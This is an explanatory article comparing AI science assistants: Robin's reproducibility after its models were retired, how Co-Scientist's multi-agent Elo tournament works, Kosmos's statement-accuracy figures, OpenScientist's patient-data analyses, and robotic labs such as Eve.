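| Model | Job in Robin | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Ranked the tests and the drugs | 19 February 2026 |
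| o4-mini | Wrote the search questions and proposals | 23 October 2026 |
| o3-mini | Part of Crow and Falcon | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Part of Crow and Falcon | 14 January 2027 |

By November, OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini among the models awaiting shutdown, which suggests that it retired the model on schedule. Anthropic had stopped accepting requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months before *Nature* published the paper. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on some of their cloud services, and OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity for a retired model, but an ordinary laboratory can't count on either.

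In May 2026 Robin's default model was still o4-mini. Unless FutureHouse has changed this since, new users have to choose another model before Robin will run. That is easy, and a newer model may well write better proposals. But FutureHouse's figures for how closely the judge matched human experts apply only to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so anyone using a different judge would have to measure the agreement again.

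Even with the old models, a repeat would not be exact, because the published results came from a version of Robin that chose its own steps, whereas FutureHouse released a notebook with fixed steps. FutureHouse had also not published a frozen, numbered version of the code that readers could match to the paper.

The literature now includes the Robin paper, which Crow could find if someone entered dry AMD today, and newer language models may have learned about ripasudil in training. A run that ranked ripasudil first might therefore only be repeating the published answer. Limiting the search to papers from before May 2025 would keep Crow from finding the Robin paper but wouldn't remove anything the models had learned in training, so a different disease would make a fairer test.

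Other laboratories can still repeat the experiments on cells, because suppliers sell ARPE-19 cells, fluorescent particles and both ROCK inhibitors, and the preprint describes the procedure. Testing whether ripasudil works in another laboratory matters much more for patients than checking that Robin would propose it again.

### How Co-Scientist works on an idea

Co-Scientist, whose *Nature* paper came out on the same day as Robin's, spends far more of its effort on improving ideas. It runs on Gemini, Google's language model, and starts from a research goal that a scientist describes. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes six kinds of agent, under a supervisor agent that plans the work and can run many of them at once:

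1. A generation agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, and a proximity agent groups similar ones so that the search covers a wide range.
2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, much as a peer reviewer would.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates.
4. An evolution agent refines and combines the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament.
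5. A meta-review agent draws general lessons from the debates and writes the final proposal.

Robin has no equivalent of the fourth step. It ranks its 30 drugs once and doesn't revise the proposals until it has laboratory data. It also has nothing like the proximity agent, which might have detected that some of Robin's lists included the same molecule under two names.

Both systems turn pairwise choices into a ranking, and the mathematics is closely related. Co-Scientist uses Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected probability that A wins is

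P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should therefore beat one rated 1,200 about 76 per cent of the time. If we define a strength s = 10^(R/400), this becomes s_A / (s_A + s_B), the same formula that Robin uses. The difference is in how the systems find the numbers. Elo adjusts two ratings after each match:

new R_A = old R_A + K × (result − expected probability)

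The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. New hypotheses can therefore join at any time, which suits a system that keeps generating them. Robin's list doesn't change during the tournament, so Robin can fit all the strengths at once and the order of the matches doesn't matter.

Repeated rounds of debate and revision should remove obvious mistakes. Google DeepMind reports that most of the computing is used for verification, with agents checking claims against papers and databases of drugs and proteins. But the evolution agent also rewrites ideas in response to a language model's preferences, and an idea can win more debates by becoming more persuasive without becoming any truer. This is less likely to happen in Robin's simpler process, because Robin writes one report on each drug and doesn't revise it. For both systems, a laboratory test is the only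 reliable check.

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), Google reports tests of five existing drugs that the system proposed repurposing for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts had narrowed down the system's list before the tests, and three of the five drugs were active against leukaemia cells.

People ran the experiments for both Co-Scientist and Robin, but with Co-Scientist they also had to interpret the results themselves. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) treats this as the main difference between the two, since Robin can evaluate data from some kinds of experiment. The article also notes that both groups presented only biological data and mostly tested simple hypotheses that a certain drug would work for a certain disease. For a laboratory that already has a good data analyst, Finch may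 not be much reason to prefer Robin.

The systems also differ in access. Google planned to offer Co-Scientist to individual researchers through a tool called Hypothesis Generation, and had given an enterprise version to organisations including the drug company Daiichi Sankyo and the US national laboratories. It did not announce a release of the code. Robin's users can read and change its prompts, so they can see, for example, how much weight the judge is instructed to give to safety.

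### Which one finds better drugs?

Nobody has published a direct comparison of Robin and Co-Scientist. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which presents another system for scientific discovery, describes them side by side but doesn't test one against the other. Their laboratory success rates don't show which is better, because Co-Scientist's drugs were tested for killing cancer cells and Robin's for increasing phagocytosis, with different doses and thresholds for success. Many drugs will also kill cells in a dish if the dose is high enough.

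To compare the two systems fairly, a laboratory would give them the same disease and cell test, take ten drugs from each, and have someone test all 20 without knowing which system proposed which. It could add ten drugs from specialised repurposing software, which typically ranks drugs using databases of genes, proteins and diseases. The Robin preprint does not compare Robin with such software, although it would be cheaper to run and easier to repeat than a set of language models.

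The comparison should also include a general-purpose model with a search tool, since one such agent did at least as well as Crow and Falcon on questions about biology papers. If it also found drugs as good as Robin's, laboratories would have little reason to set up Robin.

### From Robin to Kosmos

Kosmos spends up to 12 hours searching an existing dataset for discoveries related to a research objective, whereas Robin starts with the name of a disease and relies on people to collect new data. Kosmos can work in many fields, from neuroscience to solar cells, while FutureHouse designed Robin mainly to find treatments.

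Rodriques and Hinks consider Kosmos's main advance to be a shared "world model", a structured record of what its agents have found. Robin's agents share much less information. In each cycle, Kosmos assigns up to ten tasks to agents that search the literature or analyse data. It adds summaries of their results to the record, then uses the record to choose the next tasks. A surprising pattern in the data can therefore lead to a literature search in the next cycle, and a paper can lead to a new analysis.

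This lets Kosmos run for longer. In an average run, it performs 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code, almost ten times as much code as Robin. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which each statement cites a paper or a notebook of code.

One test of Kosmos used unpublished measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice. Researchers had switched on a group of nerve cells that control body temperature, and the mice that cooled down suffered less brain damage. Like the researchers, Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of the 15 chemicals it ranked highest were also in the researchers' top 15. Kosmos also argued that the brains weren't making more nucleotides from scratch. The data couldn't establish this, because they showed how much of each chemical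 was present but not how fast the brain was making it.

To measure accuracy, Rodriques and Hinks took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Scientists tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. They found support for 79.4 per cent of the statements, but this share varied greatly by type of statement. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

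| Type of statement | Supported | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5 |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9 |

The last row is the most important, because a discovery is usually an interpretation rather than a single number. It is also the least certain, because it covers only 19 statements. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent, and statements from the same report may share an error. Some of the failures may not be real errors, since two sound analyses of the same data can give different answers. Still, users of Kosmos should check its conclusions more carefully than its calculations.

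Rodriques and Hinks estimate that a Kosmos run does work that would take one expert 4.1 months, allowing 15 minutes to read each paper and two hours for each data analysis. Seven academic groups that worked with Edison estimated 6.1 months on average. The *Nature* paper's estimate for Robin allowed about an hour per paper, and at that rate a Kosmos run would equal about ten and a half months of work. The two systems' time savings can't be compared unless both estimates assume the same reading time per paper.

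Kosmos, Edison's newer system, does not replace Robin for someone who needs to choose an experiment. It does more of the analysis than Robin, but people still do the laboratory work. In the mouse study, they had treated the animals and measured the chemicals before Kosmos analysed the data.

### An open system for patient data

OpenScientist is a closer rival to Kosmos than to Robin. Its code is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, and it investigates questions that scientists set. In *OpenScientist* (2026), a March preprint, experts evaluated the system's findings in four clinical case studies. It analyses data that clinicians and researchers have already collected, so neither people nor robots run new experiments for it.

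Scripps AI Enablement reports that OpenScientist took 40 minutes to do an analysis of biological markers of Alzheimer's disease that had originally taken people several weeks. But the researchers had specified the analysis in advance, so the 40 minutes didn't include deciding what to do. In another case study, OpenScientist proposed hypotheses about how multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, progresses, and these held up in a separate group of 162 patients.

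The myeloma study also included a randomised dataset as a control, and OpenScientist correctly rejected the patterns in it. FutureHouse could test Finch in the same way, at little cost, by treating every well on a plate identically, labelling the wells as if they held different drugs and counting how often Finch reported an effect that wasn't there.

### Machines that run the experiment

Google has begun to connect Co-Scientist to laboratory equipment. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., August 2026) describes an extended version that worked with a semi-automated chemical vapour deposition reactor, in which hot gases react to leave a thin film on a surface. Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, materials that form sheets a few atoms thick. The reactor performed the synthesis, though "semi-automated" implies that people still did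 some of the work. The product is layered and resembles the intended material, but the team needs further experiments to confirm how its atoms are arranged.

Co-Scientist also adapted recipes for three thin semiconductors to the equipment available, and all three grew successfully on the first attempt. Robin had no information about its laboratory's equipment. According to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), Google's extension works through practical protocols and code that machines can run, which are much more detailed than Robin's outlines.

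The paper's biology result involved less automation. Co-Scientist predicted the patterns that engineered *E. coli* bacteria would form as they spread, and its predictions matched measurements that had not yet been published. Those measurements came from ordinary laboratory work, and Co-Scientist did not need to control the equipment to make its predictions.

A yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden comes closest to automating the whole cycle. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the researchers added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot that Ross King's group originally built for drug discovery. They gave the system information about the genome and metabolism of brewer's yeast, along with earlier studies. The system identifies questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the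 results, while Eve does the laboratory work.

King and Ievgeniia Tiukova, another of the researchers, expect such systems to assist scientists rather than replace them for now. People still set the priorities, judge the wider significance of the results and oversee the ethics. That is a smaller role than FutureHouse's team had, although the university's announcement doesn't specify how often someone had to step in. It also doesn't name any of the discoveries, so readers can't judge how important they were.

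Yeast is unusually easy for a robot to grow because it grows quickly in liquid and needs little care. Human RPE cells grow more slowly and are more delicate. A system that works well with yeast might need a lot of new equipment and error handling before it could run Robin's phagocytosis test.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, similarly argues that automated laboratories can complete parts of the research cycle within a particular set of equipment, but are not general scientists that can work unattended. Much of their autonomy comes from reliable scheduling software, calibrated instruments and samples that machines can identify, none of which a better language model would provide.

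Robots also don't remove the main difference between biology and fields where AI has advanced faster, which is that ideas in biology are harder to test. Zitnik and co-authors (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can check a candidate solution in mathematics almost for free, so it is worth generating huge numbers of them. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and often gives an ambiguous result. Zitnik and co-authors want AI to record which hypothesis led to each result and to revise the hypotheses as results come in, while scientists choose which experiments to run.
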